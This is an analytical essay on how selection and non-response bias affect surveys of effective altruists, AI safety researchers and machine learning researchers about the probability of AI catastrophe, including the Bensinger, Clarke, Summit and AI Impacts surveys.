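The EA Survey's questions on causes measure how much priority respondents think each should receive, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Moss and Schmiess list global poverty, climate change, animal welfare and reducing risks from AI among the options in one edition. Like signatures on an open letter, these results can't be converted into a p(doom), because someone with a low estimate may still think reducing AI risk should come first.

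The surveys do show that respondents' cause priorities vary much more with their involvement than with how they reached the survey. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reported that more involved groups tended to give longtermist causes more priority and global poverty less, although it warned against inferring too strong a relationship from imperfect measures. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which covers the 2022 survey and a 2023 supplement, has clearer results. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest priority only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a neartermist one, such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%.

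The balance between longtermist and neartermist causes therefore depends on how many highly engaged people the survey attracts. In the 2024 survey, 42.4% of highly engaged respondents and 11.7% of the others worked full time on a cause they considered impactful. The overall figure was 28.7%, which implies that about 55% of respondents were highly engaged. With that mixture, longtermist causes would lead by 38% to 21% on the 2022 and 2023 figures. If only a fifth of the movement is highly engaged, the lead shrinks to 30% against 27%, and if the share is below about 13%, neartermist causes lead.

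A reader might reasonably give more weight to highly engaged people because they do most of the work. But this is a choice about the target population, which the phrase "what effective altruists think" obscures.

The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer than in 2022. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that engagement was by far the strongest predictor of priorities. Respondents have given AI steadily higher priority since the survey first asked about it. Some of the recent rise could reflect changes in who answered rather than changes in people's views.

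The survey can partly distinguish people who changed their minds from people who stopped answering, because many respondents log in or leave an email address and can be matched across years. The team did this when the share of left-wing respondents fell in 2024 and a reader suspected that they had left the movement. The proportion who could not be matched in 2024 was only slightly higher on the left (77%) than at the centre (74%). But of the 228 left-wing respondents who could be matched, 27% now called themselves centre-left. The same comparison for AI would show whether people who once gave it a low priority had changed their minds or stopped answering.

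### AE Studio's different result

In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also works on AI alignment, ran separate surveys of 124 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. The second survey was open only to effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. About 30% agreed that the movement's shift towards longtermist causes had been positive, and about 35% disagreed.

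A member of the EA Survey team objected that the survey's much larger samples showed nearly the opposite. More than 500 respondents worked for organisations in the movement and more than 800 did direct work on a cause. Both groups gave AI and biosecurity the highest priority, so AE Studio's requirement that people be active could not explain the difference. AE Studio replied that it had asked a different question, since a respondent can call every cause promising but can't give every cause most of the resources. The EA Survey researcher agreed that this could account for some of the gap, and added that "promising" might suggest a young cause with room to grow, though that description hardly fits global health.

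Differences in who answered may explain some of the rest. AE Studio donated $40 to charity for every eligible respondent, and some people may have answered mainly for that reason. One participant in the survey of alignment researchers heard about the survey in the chat group of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and took part largely to earn it a donation. AI Safety Camp became the most common recipient, though AE Studio pointed out that only seven of the 124 researchers reported being involved with it.

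The same participant found that the way a survey recruits people could affect the opinions about AI it records. Among alignment researchers who had published a paper, about 55% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. A survey that spreads through training programmes will therefore find more support for a pause than one sent to established researchers, even if everyone answers honestly. AE Studio said that its main results held up when it filtered the sample in ways like this.

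AE Studio also asked people to predict the community's answers. The effective altruists expected other members to rank AI first and to welcome the turn towards longtermist causes. If the sample was representative, people had overestimated how much their colleagues worried about AI, as they would if worried members spoke up more. But the EA Survey suggests that the predictions were roughly right for engaged members and that AE Studio's sample was unusual. Similarly, the alignment researchers expected their colleagues to predict artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, within five years, but most did not.

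### What a census median can support

The 2024 LessWrong census was open to anyone with the link, so its median p(doom) of 30% describes only the 236 people who answered. Most of them had posted or commented on the site, and nearly half did not consider themselves part of the alignment community. The figure can't be taken as the median for the site's users or for the AI safety community without evidence about the people who didn't respond.

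The counts are more reliable than the percentages. If the question asked about catastrophe, about 59 LessWrong readers gave it a probability above 65%, and at least as many put it at 10% or less. If the respondents were sincere, these counts are minimums, because people who didn't answer could only add to them. They are enough to refute the claim that everyone on the site expects doom, or that hardly anyone does.

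If the true median among LessWrong users were 10%, selection could explain the census result only if people with estimates above 10% were about three times as likely to answer as everyone else. That seems like a large difference for a survey on so many subjects. Nothing in the census rules out a true median of 20%, which would require a much smaller difference.

Changes from one census to the next are no more reliable, because turnout can double or halve within a year, and participation varies most among the least attached members. This alone could raise or lower the median answer.

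## Surveys sent to AI safety researchers and leaders

Organisers who send a survey to a fixed list of people can calculate a response rate and compare the groups that answered with the groups they invited. Few people have done this in AI safety. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists six surveys of AI experts but only two of safety and governance researchers, both published in 2021. The median estimate was 30% in Rob Bensinger's survey and 10% in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's, on what seems to be nearly the same question.

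### What the two surveys asked

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports answers to two questions on the probability that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The first question is about this happening because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. The second is about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

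Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. They defined this as any outcome in which intelligent life from Earth dies out early or suffers a drastic and permanent loss of potential, provided that humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 23%. The definition includes wars and deliberate misuse, and even a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. Clarke and colleagues meant to count such cases but conceded that their instructions should have said so.

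Counting so many causes should have raised the figures, but the wording of the outcome may have lowered them. Clarke's team suspected that a future of drastically less value sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, although both phrases were meant to describe the same thing. They also suspected that some of their respondents had thought only of extinction.

People also disagree about how much must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. Bensinger would include the loss of a tenth of all reachable galaxies, whereas Toby Ord reserves the term for cases in which very little of humanity's potential remains. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% to the second question and added that the answer might be 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. That difference of 35 percentage points is larger than the gap between the two surveys' means.

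### Who received them

| On both invitation lists | Only on Bensinger's | Only on Clarke and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | OpenAI | AI Impacts |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | People who had recently left OpenAI | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | DeepMind | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| Open Philanthropy | | Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
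| | | Future of Life Institute |
| | | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
| | | Mila |
| | | Partnership on AI |
| | | Various independent researchers |

Bensinger sought responses from anyone at his chosen organisations who was researching long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. Clarke and colleagues sought responses from people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. Bensinger received 44 responses from about 117 people (38%), and Clarke's team received 75 from 135 (56%).

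The figure of 117 is partly a guess. The Berkeley centre's representative gave a number from memory. The Oxford institute's representative shared the survey widely, including with five to eight people who might not have qualified. At OpenAI, a colleague posted it in a chat channel with 85 members and told them to reply only if they fitted the description. Members therefore decided for themselves whether they belonged to the target population, and those who worry about AI may more readily conclude that they do.

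The AI companies missing from Clarke's list can't explain why Bensinger's figures were higher, because respondents who said they worked at OpenAI averaged 21% on Bensinger's second question, about half the overall mean, and nobody named DeepMind as an employer. The organisations that appear only on Clarke's list are a more likely cause. Several are small, and for some of them advanced AI is one concern among many. Clarke and colleagues published a short version of their results without averages by organisation, so outsiders can't check whether those groups gave lower estimates.

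### Adjusting for MIRI's share

MIRI is known for high estimates, and its staff made up very different shares of the two samples. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five (19%) named MIRI, compared with one of 43 (2%) in the other survey. On Bensinger's second question, MIRI staff gave far higher estimates than the rest.

| Respondents | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
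| Named MIRI as employer | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Named another employer | 22 | 27.8% | 26% |
| Named no employer | 17 | 44.6% | 35% |
| Everyone | 44 | 40% | 30% |

The mean for all 27 who named an employer is (5 × 80 + 22 × 27.8) / 27, or about 37%. If MIRI staff had made up only 1 in 43 respondents, as in Clarke's survey, the mean would have been (1 × 80 + 42 × 27.8) / 43, or about 29%. This removes more than half of the gap between 37% and Clarke's 23%, leaving about six points. If the answers of the 22 who worked elsewhere had a standard deviation of around 25 points, their mean would have a margin of error of about 10 points either side, so chance could account for the rest.

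Reweighting does much less to close the gap between the medians. The 22 people at other organisations had a median of 26%, still far above Clarke's 10%. A few very high answers can greatly raise a mean, but something else must have raised the median.

At most two points of the eight-point fall from 37% to 29% come from MIRI staff being more willing to answer Bensinger's survey. A group's share of the respondents depends on how many of its members the organisers invited as well as on how many replied. Bensinger found that MIRI staff were 17 of the 117 people invited to his survey, or 15%, and weighting MIRI at 15% instead of 19% gives a mean of about 35%. The other six points come from MIRI's much smaller share of the respondents in Clarke's survey, which could mean that Clarke's team invited few MIRI staff or that few of those invited replied.

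Even the two points are uncertain, because 17 respondents did not name an employer. If none of them worked at MIRI, only 29% of its invited staff answered, compared with 39% of everyone else invited. But these 17 gave higher estimates than respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. If the 17 were a mixture of MIRI staff whose estimates averaged 80% and others whose estimates averaged 27.8%, five or six of them worked at MIRI, and its staff were about 1.8 times as likely to answer as everyone else. Alternatively, people at other organisations who gave high estimates may have preferred not to say where they worked.

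Reweighting by employer also doesn't correct for selection within each organisation. If only the more worried half of the Oxford institute answered, weighting the institute correctly would still give too high a figure.

### The answer scale, the length and the author

Bensinger's survey asked respondents to fill in a number, while Clarke and colleagues had them choose from a list of 33 probabilities from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that offering so many low options gives respondents the impression that low answers are normal. The middle option was 20%, compared with 50% on an evenly spaced scale, so an unsure respondent who chose an option near the middle would have given a much lower number.

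Many respondents were unsure of their estimates. When Clarke's team asked how confident people were in their estimates of which kinds of AI catastrophe were most likely, the median answer was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 meant as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die. Many of Bensinger's respondents also described their probabilities as uncertain or unstable. An answer scale could easily have shifted such estimates, and it would have affected the typical respondent, whereas the handful of MIRI staff would not have. But nobody gave the same researchers both formats, so the size of the effect is unknown.

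Bensinger's survey was also much shorter than the other one, and he thought this might have drawn responses from people who were busier or less interested in the topic. If less interested people also tend to be less worried, their responses should have lowered his survey's risk estimates. But his survey had the lower response rate, so it is doubtful that its length persuaded many people to respond who would have refused a longer one.

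Even if everyone answered honestly, Bensinger's known views and the forum debate just before his survey could have shifted people's answers or made those who agreed with him more willing to take part. The experiment with gun-control sponsors supports the first possibility more, since the sponsor's name hardly changed who took part but seemed to push answers slightly further apart.

If non-response alone explained the difference between the two surveys, the true mean for everyone Bensinger invited would be 23%, as in the other survey. The 73 people who didn't answer would then have averaged about 13%, less than a third of the respondents' 40%. A gap that wide is hard to believe among colleagues working on the same problem. Lack of time does not seem to have kept people from answering. Among people who received the survey at the beginning of May and had three weeks to reply, about 30% responded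 and named an employer. Among those who received it in the middle of the month and had about ten days, the rate was 28%.

The wording, the answer scale and the presence of more MIRI staff are together a more plausible explanation than a large difference in willingness to answer, though they don't rule out a modest difference. An alignment researcher who summarised Bensinger's results called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked readers not to cite them as showing that experts predict a 30% chance of doom.

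Readers were also more likely to see the higher figure. Bensinger gave his medians in the post announcing his results. The main post by Clarke and colleagues covered which kinds of catastrophe researchers found most likely, and their 10% figure became known through a forum comment and a blog. A forum user later cited the Clarke post as evidence that near-certainty of doom was confined to MIRI and a few others. When someone pointed out that the post contained no overall estimate, the user linked to Bensinger's survey instead.

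### What insiders expected

In 2017, after talking to a researcher outside MIRI, Bensinger wrote down a prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Oxford and Berkeley centres would give more than a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by unsolved technical problems. In 2021, 11 of 19 respondents did so. If the true share had been 80%, a sample of 19 would contain 11 or fewer such people only about 2% of the time. Among the technical researchers alone, however, 10 of 15 gave more than 10%, and a result that low would occur by chance about one time in six.

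Non-response could explain the gap between the prediction and the result only if worried researchers were unusually reluctant to answer. By the odds rule, a true share of 80% would mean they were about a third as likely to respond as their colleagues. Bensinger thought that the field had probably changed since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his original claim. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents in Clarke's survey had lowered their estimate for the classic scenario, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes capable of taking over the world. This does not show that their total estimates fell, because they may have come to expect a different catastrophe first.

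In 2022 a forum commenter guessed that about 35% of people working full time on alignment to reduce existential risk would put the probability of doom above 80%. The researcher whose challenge had led to Bensinger's survey offered to bet at two to one that the share was lower. Bensinger then checked the answers of the 27 respondents who had done a lot of technical safety research, a different group from the 27 who had named an employer. Three of them (11%) had given an answer above 80% to at least one of his two questions, and at least two of those three worked at MIRI.

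The guess looks more accurate with a lower threshold. Five of the 27 had given 80% or more, and nine (33%) had given at least 66%. The commenter may have been right that about a third of these researchers were very pessimistic, and wrong only about the probability they would give. The commenter also had a somewhat different population in mind, and pessimism had spread through the community in the intervening year.

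Both misses were in the direction one would expect if people with high estimates are heard the most. AE Studio's finding that alignment researchers overestimated how soon their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence fits the same pattern. But other insiders missed in the opposite direction. Michael Aird, who kept the database of published estimates, predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for Bensinger's first question; the actual figures were 30% and 20%. He expected MIRI staff to average 40% and everyone else 7%. Among respondents who named an employer, MIRI staff averaged 70% and the others 19%.

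If the same outspoken people had misled everyone, Aird should have guessed too high as well. Perhaps each of them extrapolated from the most available evidence, which was years of private conversation for Bensinger and a list of public figures for Aird. Whom a person knows could cause such errors even if everybody spoke equally often, because a MIRI employee will mostly hear from people who share its outlook. These are also just a few guesses that happened to be written down. Testing the explanation properly would require checking whether the members who read the most public debate make the largest errors about what others believe.

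### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Field surveyed safety researchers along with other AI experts, and measured their views by how much they agreed with nine statements. Ten respondents were safety researchers, but their average score on every statement is a whole number of sevenths (1.57, for instance, is 11 divided by 7), which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Any of these averages would shift noticeably if one person changed their answer.

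The February 2026 survey of attendees of the Summit on Existential Security is more informative. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this event for organisation leaders and prominent thinkers who work on threats to humanity's survival. Beforehand, the organisers asked attendees how likely they thought human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers shared, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

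The question did not mention AI, so these figures are not quite estimates of p(doom). One respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about and put most of the probability on the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A third would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it after humans had gone. Comparing the 25% with the 2021 medians would not show whether the field has become more worried, because both the questions and the respondents were different.

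The published results omit how many people the organisers invited, how many answered, and how many answered but refused to share their estimates. *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, the announcement of an earlier edition, describes an invitation-only event for about 160 people. If attendance in 2026 was similar, the published answers cover 37% of those present. The mean among all 160 would be 25% instead of 34% if the other 101 averaged about 20%, which is plausible for this group.

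The organisers acknowledge that asking for consent adds a further bias to the one from who attended. Its direction is hard to guess. Someone who runs an organisation and privately expects a catastrophe may not want the estimate to circulate, even anonymously, for the reasons Bensinger gave for hiding high numbers. Someone whose estimate is 1% may fear that a lone low answer would be easy to recognise. If few people refused, the possible error in the median is limited. Suppose 30 people refused. The median of all 89 answers would be about 50% if their estimates were all higher than everyone else's, and about 14% if they were all lower. If the organisers published the number of refusals, readers would know how wide this range is without learning anybody's estimate.

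The lowest published answer was 5%. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports individual estimates as low as 0.1% in Clarke's survey, and one of Bensinger's respondents gave about 2% on both questions. If one attendee in ten had held an estimate below 5%, and such people had answered and consented as readily as the others, the chance of finding none among 59 would have been about one in 500. People with very low estimates were therefore either rare at the summit or unusually unlikely to appear in the results. The broad question would have raised some answers above 5%, but the guest list probably matters more, since someone who considers the danger remote is unlikely to lead an organisation devoted to it.

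One critic of the write-up objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. In the critic's view, the survey mainly amplified already prominent voices. Another participant in the discussion listed five groups that fit poorly into the summit's usual circle: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and human institutions, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented.

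People at MIRI and the pause campaigners generally give high estimates, while academic machine learning researchers tend to give lower ones. Inviting more people from all five groups might therefore have widened the spread of estimates more than it moved the median.

The critic also pointed out that attendees had received essays by prominent members of the community before the poll. The essays urged more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents then favoured putting more resources into it. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Any effect is more likely to have been on answers about priorities than on estimates of extinction, because the essays were about priorities.

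Selection by beliefs about timing may also have raised the estimates. Another commenter observed that people who think artificial general intelligence is far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. Attendees who expected it sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe (the correlation between expected year and probability was −0.25). The answers on catastrophe had a standard deviation of 24 points, so if the same relationship holds in the wider community, a guest list whose expected dates averaged one standard deviation earlier than the community's would raise the mean estimate of catastrophe by about six points, even if the organisers had paid no attention to anyone's p(doom).

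## Surveys of machine learning researchers as a test

Nobody knows how the safety researchers who did not respond to the two 2021 surveys would have answered. Machine learning researchers in general are easier to study because they publish papers under their own names, so an organiser can list them, contact each one, and look up basic facts about those who never reply. AI Impacts has done this, and its surveys are the best available test of whether people worried about AI are more likely to respond, even though few of the people it invites work on AI safety.

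### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the series grew from 352 respondents in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from work published the year before at five conferences and in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Most people received an announcement, an invitation and four reminders within two weeks, and 15% responded.

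The team first tested payment on two groups, each with 5% of the addresses. It offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

Respondents saw a random selection of questions, but almost all answered two about extinction or similar outcomes. For the first, they had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The second was directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw one of three versions.

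| Question in 2023 | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once machines can do every task | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

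The third question describes one way AI could cause the catastrophe in the second, so its probability should be no higher, yet its mean answer is three points higher. A computer assigned the versions at random, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Selection can't explain it either, since the same kinds of people answered both questions. Wording alone can therefore shift the mean as much as a moderate difference in willingness to answer would.

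### Katja Grace's case against a large bias

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in the AI Impacts FAQ against the suspicion that the median was 5% because so many people worried about extinction took part.

Grace first looks at what happened after people opened the survey. Of those who answered anything, 95% got to the end, which suggests that few sceptics quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Grace also works out a worst case, in which everyone who dropped out or skipped the direct extinction question was less worried than everyone who answered it. The true median would then be the observed 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

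This almost rules out a large bias from skipped questions. Grace thinks it also counts against a bias from people who never started, because if many had stayed away to avoid such questions, others should have quit when they reached them. That inference is weaker, because a researcher with strong objections would decline at the start, while someone only mildly irritated had $50 to gain by continuing.

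Few people could have known in advance that the survey would mention extinction. About 490 people, roughly 15% of those who looked at the questions, left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, including them would raise the share of answers below 5% from 42% to 51% and lower the median to just under 5%. Most of them probably left for unrelated reasons or before they reached the third page.

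Some recipients might have recognised Grace or her organisation. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including MIRI's, Oxford's and none at all, and all of them drew response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Better evidence comes from 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown and the median answer was already 5%. The 2023 survey added four venues, and the answers about extinction barely changed.

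Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety professionally are probably keener than others to take part. Several of them wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. To put an upper bound on their number, she uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The highest answer, "a great deal", which the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine", was chosen by 10.3%. Even if all of them had given high estimates and their answers were removed, the median would move only to about the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

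Her best argument concerns respondents who said they had given the subject "a little" thought (for example, it had come up in conversation a few times) or "very little" (for example, they couldn't remember thinking about it). They are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey out of fear of extinction, yet their median answer to the direct question was also 5%.

### Women and researchers educated in Asia

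For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up demographic details for a large number of people who had not responded. They report in the later journal version of their paper that most groups responded at similar rates, but women responded at about 66% of the base rate. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so having too few of them makes the published probability of disaster slightly too high.

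The error is small because women were about a tenth of the people invited. If they responded at 66% of the base rate, they would make up nearly 7% of respondents instead of 10%. Even if their mean estimate were ten percentage points below everyone else's, which is a generous assumption, raising their share to 10% would lower the survey's mean by about a third of a point.

People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate. They expected machines to surpass humans sooner, and their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. Because they are underrepresented, the published estimate is too low, whereas critics of the survey have suspected that it is too high.

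These comparisons are limited because a university's website shows where someone works and perhaps where they studied, but not what they think about extinction. Two men of the same age in the same department may differ both in their estimates and in their willingness to answer, and the survey's demographic checks would not detect either difference.

### What a steady median can hide

Grace defends a narrow claim, that worried people did not create the 5% median. Many readers care more about the mean, or about how many researchers give high estimates, and selection can change both without changing the median.

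On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 38% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, about 20% gave between 5% and 10%, and 42% gave less than 5%. If those who gave at least 10% were 1.6 times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else, they would make up only 28% of the people invited, and the survey would have overstated their share by more than a third. The median would still be 5%, because 51% of the people invited would give 5% or more. The mean would fall from 9% to about 7%, assuming that people at 10% or above averaged 20.5% and the rest averaged 2%, which reproduces the published mean.

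The result for people who had thought little about the subject protects the median against selection by interest. If at least half of each group gives 5% or more, so does at least half of any mixture of the groups, even if interested people are much more willing to respond. Selection within a group could still bias the median. An engineer who finds all speculation about the future of AI tedious may ignore the invitation, but say 1% if pressed. Another who has thought no more about extinction, but expects AI to become very powerful, may find the invitation appealing and say 10%.

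This kind of selection would not have to be strong to change the result. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. By the odds rule, that majority disappears if such people were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, slightly less than the factor of 1.5 that Christiano started from. The true median would then be slightly below 5%, perhaps 3% or 4%. Grace's conclusion mostly holds, because few readers would react differently to 4% than to 5%, but the exact figure is less certain than her argument suggests.

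A 5% estimate may also mean little when it comes from someone who can't remember thinking about the subject. Grace and colleagues cite work by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the question was asked. They gave the low answers after being shown examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that someone whose real guess was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, and that, to her knowledge, nobody has replicated the result yet. Her reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether people who have never considered a question hold a belief that a survey could misrepresent.

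### Does thinking about the risk raise the estimate?

Respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought had a median of 9% on the direct extinction question, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, in which case the higher figure deserves more attention. People may also think about the topic because they are already concerned, and a single survey can't separate these two effects.

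The preprint of their paper reports a much larger difference on the question about extremely bad outcomes, with 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot about the subject giving such an outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. These percentages can't be right as they stand, because the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5% on that question. They would also mean that about 1,000 people in these two groups gave more than 10%. Only about 1,030 people in the whole survey gave 10% or more, which would leave almost nobody among the thousand or so who had thought a moderate amount. The medians of 9% and 5% are a safer guide.

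People who have thought a lot about AI give higher estimates. If they are also more likely to respond, the survey overstates the profession's concern, whatever the cause of the link between thought and estimates. It is not known how much the 85% who did not respond had thought about the subject. About 40% of respondents reported thinking about it a lot or a great deal. That seems high for a profession in which most people work on other problems, but "a lot" meant only having thought enough to have one's own views, and many researchers would say that of themselves.

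### The dispute over a 15% response rate

The critic whose objection led to Christiano's threefold calculation also distrusted the response rate when Grace summarised the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critic said there is a consensus that rates below about 70% raise concerns about non-response bias, and that the medical journal JAMA asks for more than 60%. Respondents probably earned less than non-respondents, and were therefore younger and more often academics. They were also more likely to know the earlier surveys. The critic also complained that the preprint did not discuss the response rate until around its twentieth page.

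The critic suggested picking about 4,000 researchers at random and offering each of them $100, instead of spending about $138,000 on $50 payments. This would have cost less only if fewer than 35% of the 4,000 had answered, far below the rate the critic considered acceptable. The survey team replied that it had already tried offering $100, and that this had lowered the response rate if anything. The team also asked where the critic had got the impression that most AI researchers are unconcerned, and why that source should be less biased than a survey. The question is fair because personal impressions come from an even more selective sample, but it does not make the survey less biased.

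Grace and colleagues defend the response rate as normal. In an analysis of 199 surveys, the median rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A survey of life scientists had a rate of 15.7%. These comparisons show that the team ran the survey competently, but the result could still be inaccurate, since other large surveys of busy scientists may be biased too.

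Survey methodologists have moved away from judging surveys by a single response-rate threshold. *Against All Odds*, an analysis of 776 surveys from four cross-national projects between 1999 and 2020, found that response rates fell without an increase in non-response bias. Survey Futures, a research collaboration on survey methods, advises organisers not to aim solely for a high overall rate. It recommends drawing people at random from a known population even when few will answer, because the organisers then have the same information about those who respond and those who don't. AI Impacts is in a similar position because it wrote to everyone it could find. In a statement on the Survey Futures advice, the European Survey Research Association (ESRA, 2026) adds that non-response is one of several sources of error, including coverage and measurement.

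The critic's examples are also weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Academics and industry researchers had the same median estimate for extinction, 5%, so having too many academics would hardly affect it. But the 776 surveys covered general populations, and most of their questions were about ordinary social attitudes, so they can't show that a survey with a 15% response rate gives the right answer about human extinction. The critic was right that such a low rate leaves room for a large bias, but it doesn't mean there must be one.

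### Researchers who refuse because of the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they were written from a "doomer" perspective. This is a clear case of the selection that critics fear, since his opinion of the subject kept his answers out of the results.

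Half of the respondents in 2023 saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction, and much of the survey is about when machines will manage particular tasks. Dietterich's complaint still has some basis, because everyone who finishes is asked twice about an outcome like extinction. Even if the invitation is vague, people who look into the survey before deciding whether to take it can find this out, because AI Impacts publishes its questionnaire. It also repeats nearly all of the questions from round to round, so a researcher who disliked one edition knows roughly what the next will contain.

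Grace knows of a few such refusals. A tiny informal poll suggested to her that objections of this kind might account for about 10% of non-respondents, which she considers unlikely. In 2023 that would have been nearly 1,600 people, more than half as many as answered but less than 9% of everyone invited. Grace is right that refusals on this scale would have only a small effect. If all of these people put an extremely bad outcome at 0% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, 47% of the people invited would give less than 5%, so the median would stay at 5%. The mean would fall from 9% to a little over 8%.

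In the next round, the team added a link where people could explain why they were not taking part. Only 12 of the many thousands who didn't take the survey used it. Two of the 12 said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely support for slowing down AI and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. As Grace points out, the other answers are hard to interpret. Someone who wrote that they had no time might have found time if they had been more worried.

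### The round published in 2026

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Nearly a quarter of the respondents were therefore outside the target population, and the response rate within that population depends on how many of the people who didn't respond were also invited by mistake.

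The median for extinction or disempowerment doubled, from 5% to 10%, while the response rate fell by a third. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so when the middle of the distribution lies between the many who say 5% and the many who say 10%, a slight shift in the answers moves the median from one to the other. The doubling alone therefore doesn't show that the profession had become much more afraid or that its sceptics had stopped answering.

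Selection alone could explain even a slight shift between survey rounds. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in the new round, compared with an estimated 44% to 48% in 2023, based on the published range and medians. This increase could have occurred without anyone changing their mind if worried researchers had become 1.1 to 1.3 times as willing to answer, relative to their colleagues, as they were a year earlier.

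Other answers offer a partial check, because an influx of worried people should have affected them too. In 2023, 35% of respondents said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, compared with 34% in the new round. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%, and the share who wanted faster progress fell from 38% to 34%. The stable total for slower progress is evidence against a large change in who answered, but not against a small one. Respondents in the new round also expected machines to surpass humans at every task five years earlier than the 2023 respondents had, which could plausibly have made some of them more worried.

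The new figures set a tighter limit than the old ones on how low the true median could be. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a survey from December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, which match the AI Impacts results. With a quarter of respondents at 1% or less, the true median could be 1% only if people with estimates above 1% were about three times as likely to answer as everyone else. Christiano considered a threefold difference implausible for a survey with such a vague invitation. A true median of 5% would require a much smaller difference.

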